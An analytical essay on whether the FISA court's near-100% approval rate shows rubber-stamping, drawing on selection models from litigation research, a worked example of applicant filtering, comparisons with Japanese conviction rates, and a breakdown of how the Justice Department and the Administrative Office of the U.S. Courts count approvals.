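# Near-universal approval rates in the FISA court, ethics boards, company boards and AI review

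## The bodies, their approval rates and the dispute over them

Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) in 1978 to rule in secret on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance. Between 1979 and 2012, US government agencies made about 33,900 requests and the judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Clarke's 2014 law review essay, *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, starts from that rate. The rate covers only signed applications on which a judge ruled, and applications that a judge changed and then granted count as approved.

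Critics suspect the FISA court of rubber-stamping, or approving requests without a review that could have changed the outcome. Defenders reply that government lawyers drop or repair requests they expect the court to refuse, so the judges mostly see ones that will pass. People have much the same argument about research ethics committees and company boards, which also seldom turn proposals down.

### Who asks, who decides and who hears the other side

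Only the executive branch can apply to the FISA court. The Chief Justice of the United States picks its eleven judges from the federal district courts, and they serve terms of up to seven years alongside their ordinary work. Before the court orders electronic surveillance, the government has to establish probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one, and that the target uses the phone line or account in question. Some other orders have a lower bar. For business records, the government needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that the material is relevant to an investigation, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a guide from the privacy group EPIC.

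An ordinary criminal wiretap requires probable cause about a particular crime. The government usually needs some evidence of crime to get a FISA order against an American too, so for Americans the two standards are closer than they look. Donohue (2013), a Georgetown law professor, pointed out in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that an American mostly counts as a foreign agent only through espionage, sabotage, terrorism or entering the country under a false identity.

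The proceeding is ex parte, meaning the judge hears only the side making the request, and the target does not learn of it. Since 2015 the FISA court has been able to call on a standing panel of outside experts (amici) when a case raises a new question of law. According to EPIC, it had done so 29 times by the end of 2023, but never for an application to watch a particular person.

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve a researcher's plan for a study on human subjects before the study starts. US federal rules require at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. The members ask whether the study keeps risks to its subjects low, whether the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and whether people will understand what they are consenting to. The board can approve the study, require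 changes or disapprove it. A single experienced member can review many low-risk studies alone, but only the full board can disapprove one. A count of single-member decisions would therefore include no refusals, however careful the reviews were. No one represents the future subjects at the review, although the members are there partly to consider them.

A company's board of directors votes on proposals from the executives it supervises, such as budgets, acquisitions and share issues. Its standard is the loosest of the three. Directors owe the company care and loyalty, but American courts rarely second-guess a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. The executives write the papers the board reads, and the chief executive often has a seat on it. Outside directors can object, but usually nobody is assigned to argue against a proposal. Unlike a judge,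 a board can replace an executive who keeps bringing it bad proposals.

### One request, from draft to ruling

The fullest public account of how a request moves through the FISA court is the *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, in which Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, answered questions from the Senate. Its account begins with the proposed application, or read copy, which Justice Department lawyers must normally submit at least seven days before they want the court to consider the request. This draft is nearly final but lacks the signatures of senior officials that the statute requires.

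A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute, often calling the Justice Department to get more facts or raise a concern. The lawyer then writes an analysis for the judge, listing any weaknesses. In it, the lawyer may recommend that the judge require more information, impose special reporting duties or shorten the surveillance period.

One of the eleven judges is on duty in Washington each week. The duty judge reads the draft and the analysis and decides provisionally whether to approve without a hearing, attach conditions, ask for more information or hold a hearing first. The staff lawyer passes this view back to the government. Much of the later argument about the approval rate is about this step, because it gives the government a good idea of how the judge will rule before it files anything that will appear in the statistics.

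The government can then add information, amend the application, file it unchanged, ask for a hearing to contest the conditions, or file nothing. If it goes ahead, it files the final, signed application, and the judge rules on it. The judge may still shorten the duration or redraft the order. The result is a modified approval, which the reviewer gives only after changing the terms or having them changed. A judge inclined to refuse prepares a statement of reasons, but the government sometimes withdraws an application once it learns that refusal is coming.

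In a hypothetical example, the government sends in 100 draft applications and the judge objects to 20. The lawyers fix 15 of those and abandon 5, then file 95 final applications, all of which are approved. The official approval rate is 100%, although the judge objected to a fifth of the drafts.

Walton wrote that the figures reporters quoted covered only final applications that the government submitted and the court acted on, and left out the many that the government altered or held back beforehand. In a second letter, dated October 11, 2013, he reported that over three months, 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes that resulted from the court's questions or actions. He added that deciding what counts as such a change, and whether the court alone caused it, "can be a judgment call." The court was describing its own work, and outsiders had no drafts to compare with the final versions.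 Still, the procedure is specific enough to be hard to reconcile with the idea that judges sign whatever arrives.

### The argument after June 2013

Critics complained about the FISA court's approval rate before the leaks that made it famous. Theodore Ruger, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in 2007, in a passage Clarke quotes, that the government's success rate was "unparalleled in any other American court." Common Dreams' *1,856 to Zero* (May 3, 2013) reported that the court had approved all 1,856 applications made in 2012 for electronic surveillance and physical searches.

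The subject became front-page news a month later, when the Guardian posted a four-page order from the court on June 5 (Kris, 2014, *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things*). The order was part of a programme under which the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk. President Obama assured the public that the programmes had "congressional oversight and judicial oversight." Within days the Wall Street Journal published its count of 11 refusals, and *FISA Court Has Rejected .03 Percent Of All Government Surveillance Requests* (2013) contrasted that count with the president's assurance.

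People relied so heavily on the figure partly because little else about the court was public. From 1978 to 2001 the court issued more than 14,000 orders but only one public opinion, according to *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021). The Justice Department's annual report to Congress gave the number of applications and denials but did not identify the targets, as *Every Secret Court Order for Your Data, Since the Patriot Act* (Fung, 2013) explained in June 2013.

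Donohue testified, in a passage that Clarke quotes, that such a remarkable success rate raised a "serious question" about whether the court was performing its intended function. Ruger's position was more nuanced by 2013. He told a reporter, in remarks that Techdirt's *How Three Decades Of Conservative Chief Justices Turned The FISA Court* (2013) reprinted, that the court's modifications suggested judges were "taking a real look" at applications. He did not think this settled whether the court was a balanced check on the government.

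Other critics objected less to the approval rate than to how the court worked. In the radio report *FISA Court Appears To Be Rubber Stamp For Government Requests*, Mike German of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a former FBI agent, told Temple-Raston that he did not think the court was necessarily a rubber stamp. He objected to its secrecy and the lack of an opposing side. The ACLU also complained, in a statement quoted in CSIS's *Fact Sheet*, that the court had generally read surveillance law "in the broadest possible way." That complaint is about what the judges approved, and it would apply even if the approval rate were much lower.

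HuffPost's *Reflections on the FISA Court* also raised the concern that Republican presidents had first appointed ten of the court's eleven judges to the federal bench. The Federation of American Scientists answered that the approval rate had been near 100% both before and after John Roberts became Chief Justice. This shows that Roberts's own choices did not change the rate, but it doesn't address the broader suspicion about Republican appointments, since Republican presidents had appointed every Chief Justice who ever picked the court's members. Clarke replies more convincingly that ordinary federal judges, who are a politically mixed group, approve wiretap applications about as often.

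Clarke thinks the rate alone shows almost nothing, because agencies have little reason to file requests they expect to lose. He still calls the court's secrecy and one-sided hearings reasonable grounds for concern. Those who play down the rate disagree about why it is so high. James Carr, a former judge of the court, credited the low standard of probable cause, "not spinelessness or excessive deference to the government." Clarke rejects this because, if a low bar explained the result, judges should approve fewer requests where the bar is higher, and they do not. Joel Brenner, once the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), told Temple-Raston that the court had "taken a wire brush" to some applications.

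A few writers took positions in between. In *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, Lin (2015) guessed from how organisations normally behave that officials get informal feedback and revise their requests before filing them. Lin concluded that "probably neither story is entirely true." Congress created the panel of amici in 2015. Clarke had predicted that an occasional opponent in the most significant cases would not change the approval rate, since routine requests would go through as before. The dispute continued after that reform. Emptywheel's *Confirmed* (2017) still maintained that the court "gets a bad rap," but conceded that a recent opinion from the court had shaken that belief.

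### Three questions behind one phrase

In much of this dispute, people are arguing about different things, because "rubber stamp" can mean that the reviewer doesn't read the request, that the review couldn't change the outcome, or that the approved requests are unsound.

The FISA court has a decent case that it reads the applications it receives. According to Walton, a staff lawyer writes an analysis of every application, and the court keeps the analysis and the judge's notes for whoever handles the renewal.

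Strictly speaking, rubber-stamping means review that could not change the outcome. The 24.4% figure suggests that the court's review sometimes did change it, but a changed request may still end in surveillance of the same person for a slightly shorter time. The court has also issued broader refusals. EPIC notes that in 2011 it held that one NSA method of collecting internet traffic violated the Constitution, because it picked up more than 50,000 purely domestic communications a year without adequate safeguards. That ruling concerned the rules of a whole programme, so it is weak evidence about how a judge treats a routine application.

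A diligent review can still reach an unsound decision, as the bulk phone-records programme shows. The FISA court first approved the programme in May 2006, and many different judges renewed it dozens of times, about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Walton wrote that staff and judges spent more time on these applications than on others, in a process he called "more exacting." In May 2015, a federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. Lynch wrote that opinion after hearing lawyers on both sides, which the FISA judges normally could not do. On the appeals court's reading of the statute, each renewal was a wrongful approval, meaning that the request did not meet the standard the reviewer was there to apply.

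A judge who hears only one side depends on that side for the facts, so close reading offers limited protection against false statements. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said at the hearing where Donohue testified that the court had rebuked the government for "systemic noncompliance" and for substantial misrepresentations to the court (transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, 2018).

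An approval can also come with substantial objections, which a table of outcomes does not show. In March 2026 the FISA court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the records the law requires, but still authorised another year of collection (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*).

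Very different kinds of review can produce an approval rate of 100%. An ethics committee might approve a careful laboratory's studies without reading them, and every study might be harmless. A company board might study each paper closely but have no practical way to stop a founder who controls the votes. A strict reviewer might approve everything because applicants have learned what not to send.

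Refusals are no easier to interpret. In 1981 the Justice Department asked the FISA court to approve a physical search but filed a memorandum with the application arguing that the court had no power to do so. Donohue recounts that the judge refused, as the government had argued the court must, which left the executive branch free to claim that it could search on its own authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Surveillance Court Orders Govt to Respond to EFF Motion* cautioned that nobody could conclude from the court's annual figures that the process was "functioning as intended, or that it needs to be curbed or refined."

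## Why strict and lax reviewers can have the same approval rate

An approval rate depends on both what the reviewer does and which requests people choose to send. In the 1980s, economists who study courts worked out what this means for ordinary lawsuits, and Clarke later adapted their reasoning to the FISA court. The argument explains fairly well how a court could approve nearly everything, whether it is strict or lax.

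### Which disputes reach a judge

Many lawsuits settle, so judges and juries decide only some of them. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that the decided cases are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes.

Their model places every dispute on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further right the dispute lies. The legal standard is a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins any case at or beyond it. Both sides know where the standard is, but each can only estimate where their own case lies, with some error. From that estimate each side works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if

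p − d > (C − S) / J

where p is the plaintiff's estimate of that chance, d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling and J is the sum at stake. In other words, they fight only if they disagree by enough to outweigh what a settlement would save them.

Disagreements large enough to cause a trial mostly arise in close cases. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), give an example in which the defendant always thinks the plaintiff's case is one standard deviation weaker than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff estimates a 50% chance of winning and the defendant estimates 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If the plaintiff thinks the case falls two standard deviations short, the estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of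 about 2 points. Priest and Klein assumed that settling saves about a third of the sum at stake, in which case the close case goes to trial and the weak one settles.

If trials consist of close cases, plaintiffs should win about half of them. Priest and Klein predicted that if both sides had equal amounts at stake, the win rate would approach 50% as their estimates became more accurate, whether the legal standard was strict or lenient. They concluded that nobody could infer the standard, or the quality of the cases, from the win rate.

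The idea that trials are an unusual sample has held up well. Klerman and Lee's best evidence is a study by Studdert and Mello, in which experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including claims that had settled. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. The evidence for the 50% prediction is weaker. Chang found "strongly suggestive" support for the model in about half a million Taiwanese records, but most studies find win rates that are not close to 50%.

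Klerman and Lee also argue that a change in the win rate can be evidence about the standard, because litigants predict outcomes imperfectly and so select cases only partly. How much we can infer from an approval rate therefore depends largely on how thoroughly applicants filter what they submit.

### Clarke's version for requests with no opponent

In lawsuits, the clear cases tend to settle and the close ones go to trial. An agency that wants a surveillance order has nobody to settle with. As Clarke points out, its only alternative to filing is to go without the order, so it files the clear winners and leaves out the doubtful ones. The reasoning that predicts a win rate near 50% in lawsuits therefore predicts one near 100% for surveillance applications, provided that filing imposes some burden and the agency can tell what will pass.

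Clarke thinks both conditions hold at the FISA court. Applications take up staff time, and the Justice Department has complained that they force agencies to "divert scarce intelligence experts" to paperwork. Losing is also embarrassing for lawyers who appear before the same few judges year after year. Lin suspects that refusals count against officials in their performance reviews. An agency that has filed tens of thousands of requests also has a good idea of what will pass, and it usually learns the judge's provisional view before it files.

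Clarke relies heavily on that advance signal and explains why in a footnote. Without it, a good request might have an 80% chance of approval and a very good one 90%. A sensible agency would still file such requests, and enough would be denied to keep its approval rate well below 99.97%. Once the judge has indicated a view, the agency can revise the request until it is nearly certain to pass, or drop it. Clarke calls this a supposition, but it fits the procedure that Walton described.

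### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 100 possible requests, with merits spread evenly from 0 to 100. The reviewer estimates each request's merit with an error of up to 10 points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely, and approves the request if the estimate is at least b, the bar. A request whose merit m is within 10 points of the bar has a (m − b + 10) / 20 chance of approval. Requests further above the bar are always approved, and those further below are always rejected.

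The agency knows the bar, b, and the merit of its own requests. It files a request only if the chance of approval is at least t, so it files every request with a merit of at least b − 10 + 20t.

If the reviewer's bar is 70 and the agency files only requests with at least a 90% chance of approval, it files the 22 requests with merits of 78 or higher. Twenty of them are certain to pass, and the other two have an average chance of 95%, so the reviewer refuses 0.1 requests on average. The approval rate is 21.9 out of 22, or 99.5%. The table gives the results for a lower bar and for less cautious agencies, including one that files every request.

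| Bar | Agency files if its chance is | Requests filed | Refused on average | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90% or better | 22 | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 90% or better | 72 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 70 | 10% or better | 38 | 8.1 | 79% |
| 20 | 10% or better | 88 | 8.1 | 91% |
| 70 | anything | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| 20 | anything | 100 | 20 | 80% |

As long as the agency filters, the strict reviewer and the lax one refuse the same number of requests. The expected number of refusals is 10(1 − t)², and the bar does not appear in it. The bar only changes how many safe requests the agency files alongside the risky ones, since the approval rate is

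1 − 10(1 − t)² / (110 − b − 20t).

With a cautious agency, lowering the bar from 70 to 20 moves the approval rate by less than half a percentage point, even though the lax reviewer approves more than three times as many requests. Making the agency bolder, so that it files at 10% instead of 90%, moves the rate by 21 points at the higher bar and 9 points at the lower one. With a bold agency, the same change in the bar moves the rate by 12 points. This fits Klerman and Lee's conclusion that win rates carry some information when selection is weak, but there is hardly any in an approval rate of 99.97%.

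Data from real lawsuits also suggest that the cost of filing matters. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997), a study of more than 200,000 federal civil cases, assumed that the cost of litigating varies more among individuals than among companies, so the individuals who sue include many whose costs are low. As the study predicted, cases brought by individuals went to trial more often than cases brought by companies, and the plaintiffs won less often.

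Clarke's argument about cost is weaker than it looks, though, if it has to work without the advance signal. Let an order be worth v to the agency, let filing cost c, and let a refusal do further damage r. The agency gains from filing if its chance of approval is at least

t = (c + r) / (v + r).

If an order is worth 100, filing costs 10 and a refusal does no further damage, the agency files whenever the chance of approval is above 10%. For it to file only when the chance is above 90%, with the same filing cost, a refusal would have to do damage worth 800, eight times the value of the order. Embarrassment would have to be severe to do that much damage, particularly to an agency that thinks it is looking for terrorists.

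The signal removes the difficulty. Suppose the bold agency sends the strict reviewer 38 drafts and the reviewer gives its view of each one. About 30 clear the bar. If the agency files only those, and the reviewer doesn't change its mind, the approval rate rises from 79% to 100%, though neither the agency nor the bar has changed. Filing and refusal need only be burdensome enough that the agency doesn't bother with requests it knows will fail. The same thing happens with a bar of 20, so the signal gives a lax reviewer a 100% approval rate too.

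### What filtering leaves open

Applicants screen their requests against the bar they expect the reviewer to apply, and Clarke's argument does not show that this bar is the right one. Suppose that the law, properly applied, requires a merit of 60. In the cautious agency's case, a reviewer with a bar of 70 makes no wrongful approvals, while a reviewer with a bar of 20 makes about 72 approvals, of which 32 are wrongful. Both reviewers approve more than 99% of the requests they receive, and in both cases the agency's lawyers can truthfully say that they screened every request and dropped those that would not pass.

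Clarke observes that a process strict enough to satisfy the FISA court's harshest critics might still approve every application. A process as lax as those critics fear might do the same. The high approval rate therefore doesn't prove rubber-stamping, which is what Clarke set out to show, but the court's defenders can't cite the rate as evidence that the approvals were sound either.

Filtering also depends on the reviewer being able and willing to refuse, and on the applicant caring about a refusal. If a reviewer approves everything, careful preparation is wasted effort. *Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2000) uses this point in a very similar dispute. Japanese district courts convicted 49,598 of 49,643 defendants in 1994, or 99.9%, and the dispute is over whether prosecutors charge only people who are obviously guilty or judges convict whoever comes before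 them.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen considered every combination of careful or cursory prosecutors with judges who were fair or biased toward conviction. They ruled out cursory prosecutors with fair judges, because those prosecutors would lose regularly and the conviction rate was high. They also doubted that prosecutors would stay careful for long before biased judges, since they would have little reason to keep up the effort. The two remaining combinations, careful prosecutors with fair judges and cursory prosecutors with biased judges, have the same conviction rate but very different numbers of innocent people in prison.

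Defenders of a reviewer can make a better argument by showing that applicants spend a lot of effort weeding out weak requests than by citing the approval rate. Applicants who do this probably expect somebody to stop the weak requests, but that need not be the reviewer. Ramseyer and Rasmusen concede that prosecutors answer to politicians, who might want innocent people left alone whatever the judges did. Similarly, an agency might check a surveillance application carefully because senior officials have to sign it, or because a leak would be humiliating.

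### Deference, a low standard and one-sided information

Another explanation of the FISA court's approval rate puts less weight on what the government holds back and more on the judges' deference to the government. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Rubber Stamp, Not A Court* (2013) quotes Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, who called faith in the court "dramatically misplaced." She argued that courts had already weakened protections against searches in ordinary police cases and would weaken them further where national security was at stake. She also objected to the kind of judge appointed to the FISA court.

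Clarke points out that judges of all political backgrounds approve ordinary wiretaps and delayed-notice searches about as often as the FISA court approves its applications. This is a good answer to anyone who blames Republican appointees for the court's approval rate. It doesn't answer the suspicion that judges of every background defer when they hear only from the government, because the judges in his comparison would be deferring too. Clarke accepts that this objection is credible, but replies that the argument should then be about one-sided hearings in general, and that critics should say whether they also object to ordinary wiretap orders.

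A FISA judge also has practical reasons to approve. The judge must prepare a statement of reasons to refuse an application, and the government can appeal the refusal, but the judge only has to sign to approve a routine one. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge who denies that the court is a rubber stamp, described such approvals in Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*: "I'm just signing off. I'm not writing an opinion." The government is the only party to the case, so nobody appeals an approval. According to *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court* (2024), the court that hears FISA appeals first sat in 2002, 24 years after Congress created it. A mistaken refusal is therefore more likely to be challenged than a mistaken approval, though this doesn't prove that judges approve requests they doubt.

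Ramseyer and Rasmusen tested whether incentives like these matter by following the careers of 321 Japanese judges. Judges who sat alone and acquitted a defendant spent about an extra year and a half in less desirable branch offices over the next decade. The judges whose careers suffered had mostly acquitted on points of law, often in politically charged cases. Judges who found that prosecutors had charged the wrong person did not seem to suffer, so Ramseyer and Rasmusen concluded that the conviction rate in routine cases came from prosecutors' choices. The FISA court's eleven refusals in 33 years are too few for a similar study.

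James Carr, a former FISA judge, attributes the court's high approval rate to the legal standard. In *Prepared Remarks of James G. Carr* (2013), he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the standard was "much lower" than for a conventional search warrant and that judges "must issue" the order once the government met it. On this account, a judge who approves nearly everything is applying the law as Congress wrote it.

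Clarke objects that approval rates are no lower where the standard is higher. This shows that a high approval rate doesn't require a low standard, but not that the FISA standard has no effect, because on Clarke's own theory the rate barely responds to the standard. In the worked example, lowering the standard mostly increases the number of requests, from 22 to 72. Carr's explanation may therefore account for the large number of orders the government wins without explaining why the court denies so few applications.

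In a footnote, Clarke mentions another weakness in the comparison with ordinary wiretaps. Defendants can usually ask a trial judge to throw out wiretap evidence, so prosecutors have to prepare for a second, hostile review even if the first judge approves everything. Vladeck (2013), in *Two FISA Data Questions for Joel Brenner*, wrote that later courts had struck down no FISA orders in this way. Similar approval rates could therefore have quite different causes. The rates also differ slightly. In the figures that Emptywheel compared, the FISA court refused 8 of 1,485 applications outright, while judges refused 2 of 3,170 ordinary wiretap requests. This small difference counts against Carr's argument, since the court with the supposedly lower standard refused a larger share.

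The magazine Reason objected to Carr's explanation on different grounds, arguing that a low standard for individual targets can't explain why the court accepted controversial readings of the law. James Robertson, another former FISA judge, similarly said that the court's work was "not adjudication, but approval," and that this suited individual warrants but not setting rules for whole programmes (quoted in Common Dreams, *What You Need to Know About the FISA Court*, 2014).

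A third possibility is that the judges apply a demanding standard to incomplete information. Carr, however, called the government "really an honest broker" in The World's *Former FISA judge offers solution to restore confidence in court* (2013), and said that, at least in his time on the court, it alerted the judges whenever an application raised something new.

But suppose the agency in the worked example leaves out enough awkward facts to make every request look 30 points better than it is. A reviewer with a bar of 70 is then in effect applying a bar of 40. The cautious agency files 52 requests instead of 22, and the approval rate is 99.8%. If the law requires a merit of 60, about 12 of those approvals are wrongful, even though the reviewer may have read every page closely and applied the standard strictly.

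Clarke's challenge to critics about ordinary wiretap orders applies here too, but Carr's testimony gives a reason to treat FISA orders differently. The subject of an ordinary search finds out about it and can challenge it or sue, while the target of a FISA order almost never can, so omissions in a FISA application are less likely to come to light.

These explanations are compatible with one another and with filtering. A government would win nearly every time if it screened its requests against a low standard and the judges rarely heard opposing arguments.

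### Observations that could separate the readings

The number of requests reveals more than the share approved. *Convictions versus conviction rates* (2009) makes this point about prosecutors, who can always raise their success rate by taking only the strongest cases. It warns that a system that judges them by this rate and ignores the number of convictions is open to abuse. But the number of requests means little without some idea of how many the applicant could have made. A strict reviewer would also receive 72 requests from a cautious agency that had about 330 candidates to choose from.

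Ramseyer and Rasmusen could compare charges with arrests because the police record arrests. Japanese prosecutors charged 17.5% of the people arrested for Criminal Code offences, compared with roughly 42% for felonies in the United States. This supports the view that Japanese prosecutors are choosy. Intelligence agencies publish no equivalent count of the people they considered watching but decided not to.

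Changes that the reviewer demands are direct evidence that the review had an effect. Walton's *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* reports such changes in 24.4% of matters. If all of those matters had been refused instead, the approval rate would have been about 76%. Lin notes that critics could still call that a rubber stamp, though it is far below 99%. Vladeck objects that the letter counts questions about how an agency will handle data together with cuts in what it may collect, which are very different. A useful count would record whether each change altered the target, the method or the duration. A low count would not prove that the reviewer is lax, since experienced applicants may have learned to draft what the reviewer wants.

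Changes in who applies or who reviews are useful because applicants have not yet adjusted. Suppose a reviewer with a bar of 70 replaces one with a bar of 20, and the cautious agency doesn't know. It files its usual 72 requests, and the new reviewer approves 30 of them, or 42%. Once the agency has learned, it files 22 and the rate returns to 99.5%. If the lax reviewer instead replaces the strict one, the rate barely changes, because the agency keeps sending its 22 strong requests and the lax reviewer approves them all. An unchanged rate after a change of reviewer is therefore poor evidence that the standard stayed the same.

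A newcomer who doesn't know the reviewer's standard is informative for the same reason. If it files everything, the strict reviewer approves 30% of its requests and the lax one approves 80%, even though experienced applicants do equally well with both. An applicant's budget also affects its success rate. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that better-funded prosecutors would bring weaker cases and lose more of them, although their model predicts the opposite if the extra money goes mainly into preparing existing cases.

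Researchers who use such changes have to account for applicants adjusting what they bring. Stiglitz (2026) calculated bounds for this kind of selection in a study of agencies' results in court around the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end Chevron deference, judges' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

Planted tests don't depend on applicants' choices. In the worked example, a request with a merit of 40 always fails at a bar of 70 and always passes at a bar of 20, so one such request would distinguish the two reviewers. Real reviewers are less predictable, so estimating a catch rate (the share of requests deserving refusal that the reviewer stops) would take many planted tests. The planted defects also have to resemble the ones that matter, because a reviewer who reliably spots a missing signature might never notice a missing fact.

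In an audit, an auditor checks against the standard a sample of the real requests that a reviewer approved. With the legal requirement at 60, the auditor would find that none of the strict reviewer's approvals were wrongful and about 44% of the lax reviewer's were. The auditor needs the agency's underlying files, because when the agency has made every request look 30 points better than it is, an auditor who reads only the applications will find nothing wrong.

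## What the FISA court's own statistics count

Two US government offices publish yearly figures on the FISA court's decisions, and the figures differ considerably. In its letter to Congress about 2025, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 254 final applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. Of these, 250 included a request for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and changed the proposed order in eight of them. The letter also gives figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which counted 257 proposed applications. Of these, the FISA court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

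Anyone who wants an approval rate for 2025 therefore has several to choose from.

| Requests counted | What counts as approved | Number | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final applications for electronic surveillance | Any approval, changed or not | 250 of 250 | 100% |
| Final applications for electronic surveillance | Approval without changes | 242 of 250 | 97% |
| Proposed applications for surveillance or searches | Anything short of a full denial | 254 of 257 | 99% |
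| Proposed applications for surveillance or searches | Granted as proposed or modified | 239 of 257 | 93% |
| Proposed applications for surveillance or searches | Granted as proposed | 157 of 257 | 61% |

The critics of 2013 were using a rate like the one in the first row.

### Why the two counts differ

The Justice Department counts only final applications, so it reports a modification only if the judge changed the order after the government had a chance to revise its application.

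The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts starts counting earlier in the process. According to its 2024 report, it counts every final application and every draft that the government abandoned after learning that the court would not grant it as proposed. It records an abandoned draft as a denial. It records an order as modified if the court's assessment led to a substantive change, even if the government made the change itself before filing the final version. This rule for modifications probably explains most of the gap between eight modifications and 82. The difference between 257 and 254 equals the number of full denials, which suggests that the government never filed final versions of those three requests.

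The government made three requests for business records in 2025. The Department of Justice reports that the court approved all three without modification, while the Administrative Office reports that the court modified all three. Both counts are correct if the government's lawyers rewrote each order before they filed it.

Even the second count misses some of the court's influence. It covers changes to the proposed order, the document the judge signs, but not changes to the application, which contains the government's facts and arguments. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts acknowledges that the court's questions sometimes lead the government to add facts to support probable cause. If the order stays the same, the request still counts as granted.

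In the earlier example of 100 drafts, the lawyers fix 15 and abandon five. The Administrative Office would report the five abandoned drafts as denials, but it would count the 15 as modified only if the fixes changed the orders. The share granted as proposed could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 95%, even though the judge objected to 20 of the 100 drafts. Neither count includes requests the government drops before sending a draft.

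Annual counts can also omit a refusal if it comes the year after the application. On January 28, 2025, the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that July (ODNI, 2025). The judge found no probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agents were using each of the places the FBI wanted to monitor. Yet the Justice Department reported that the court approved all 250 electronic surveillance applications made in 2025.

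One possible explanation is that the FBI applied in 2024. The Administrative Office listed one electronic surveillance application as pending at the end of that year, and the Justice Department wrote in its letter that the court acted in 2025 on one application from the year before, but did not give the result. Neither office identifies it as the FBI's request. If it was, the main totals for both years exclude the refusal.

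ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) does include the January refusal, because it counts all orders that granted or denied an application. It lists 278 such orders for 2025, down from 342 in 2024. These totals also cover surveillance of Americans abroad, so they aren't directly comparable with the 254 or the 257. The 2024 total matches the Administrative Office's figures, which are 307 rulings on surveillance and searches plus 35 on Americans abroad.

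### How the second count came about

The Administrative Office's count grew out of the FISA court's objection to the figures in the press. When Walton (2013) wrote to the Senate in July 2013, the court had just begun to record how often its questions changed an application. The 24.4% in his October letter was the first result, for July to September. It covered substantive changes to the information the government provided as well as to the powers the court granted. He believed the three months were typical and promised to tell Congress if later figures suggested otherwise.

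He had no earlier counts to compare them with, though, and they covered the first full months after the leaks. Everyone involved knew that critics were accusing the court of approving whatever it received, so the judges had an unusual reason to ask questions and the staff had a reason to record them.

People who already disagreed about the court interpreted the 24.4% figure in opposite ways. Brenner said that the court "bounces a quarter" of the government's applications, according to the technology magazine CIO. That is an overstatement, because an application counted towards the 24.4% even if the judge approved it after the government added a paragraph of evidence. Vladeck called the data "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was objecting to, and doubted that the court was resisting as forcefully as he would like.

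Since June 2, 2015, the USA FREEDOM Act has required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish how many requests the court received, granted, modified and denied under each legal power, according to the office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The first report covered only part of 2015, and the office has listed partial denials separately since its 2016 report, so 2016 is the natural starting point for comparisons.

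The Administrative Office defines a modification more narrowly than Walton did, leaving out changes to the government's information. In 2024, the court modified 64 of 307 requests for surveillance and searches and denied another 15 in part, a total of 26%. That is slightly above Walton's figure, even with the narrower definition. But Walton counted every kind of matter before the court, including business records, so the difference doesn't show that the judges became stricter.

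### Refusals in 2017 and changes since

Rejections soon appeared to rise sharply under the new rules. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected a record number of applications in 2017, 26 in full and 50 in part out of 1,614, compared with only 21 in the previous 40 years or so.

The comparison exaggerates the change. For most of those 40 years, the public figures came from the Justice Department and left out abandoned drafts, which the Administrative Office counts as denials. A fairer comparison is with 2016, when the new rules already applied. emptywheel's *The FISA Court Accepted 9% Fewer Combined Applications Last Year* (2018) makes that comparison for combined applications, which request both electronic surveillance and a physical search. Full denials rose from eight in 2016 to 18 in 2017, although the government made fewer such requests.

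The table adds the two most recent years. The first three rows cover only combined applications, while the last two also include requests for surveillance alone or a search alone.

| Requests counted | Year | Granted as proposed | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined applications | 2016 | 79% | 8 |
| Combined applications | 2017 | 70% | 18 |
| Combined applications | 2024 | 75% | 0 |
| Surveillance, searches or both | 2024 | 74% | 0 |
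| Surveillance, searches or both | 2025 | 61% | 3 |

Emptywheel offered several explanations for the 2017 figures. Agencies may have been using newer methods, such as hacking or copying whole servers, which would lead judges to add privacy conditions. Partial denials could mean the government was asking to monitor phone numbers or accounts with weaker links to the target. Emptywheel was most alarmed by the full denials, because they suggested the government was trying to watch people whom the court did not accept as foreign agents.

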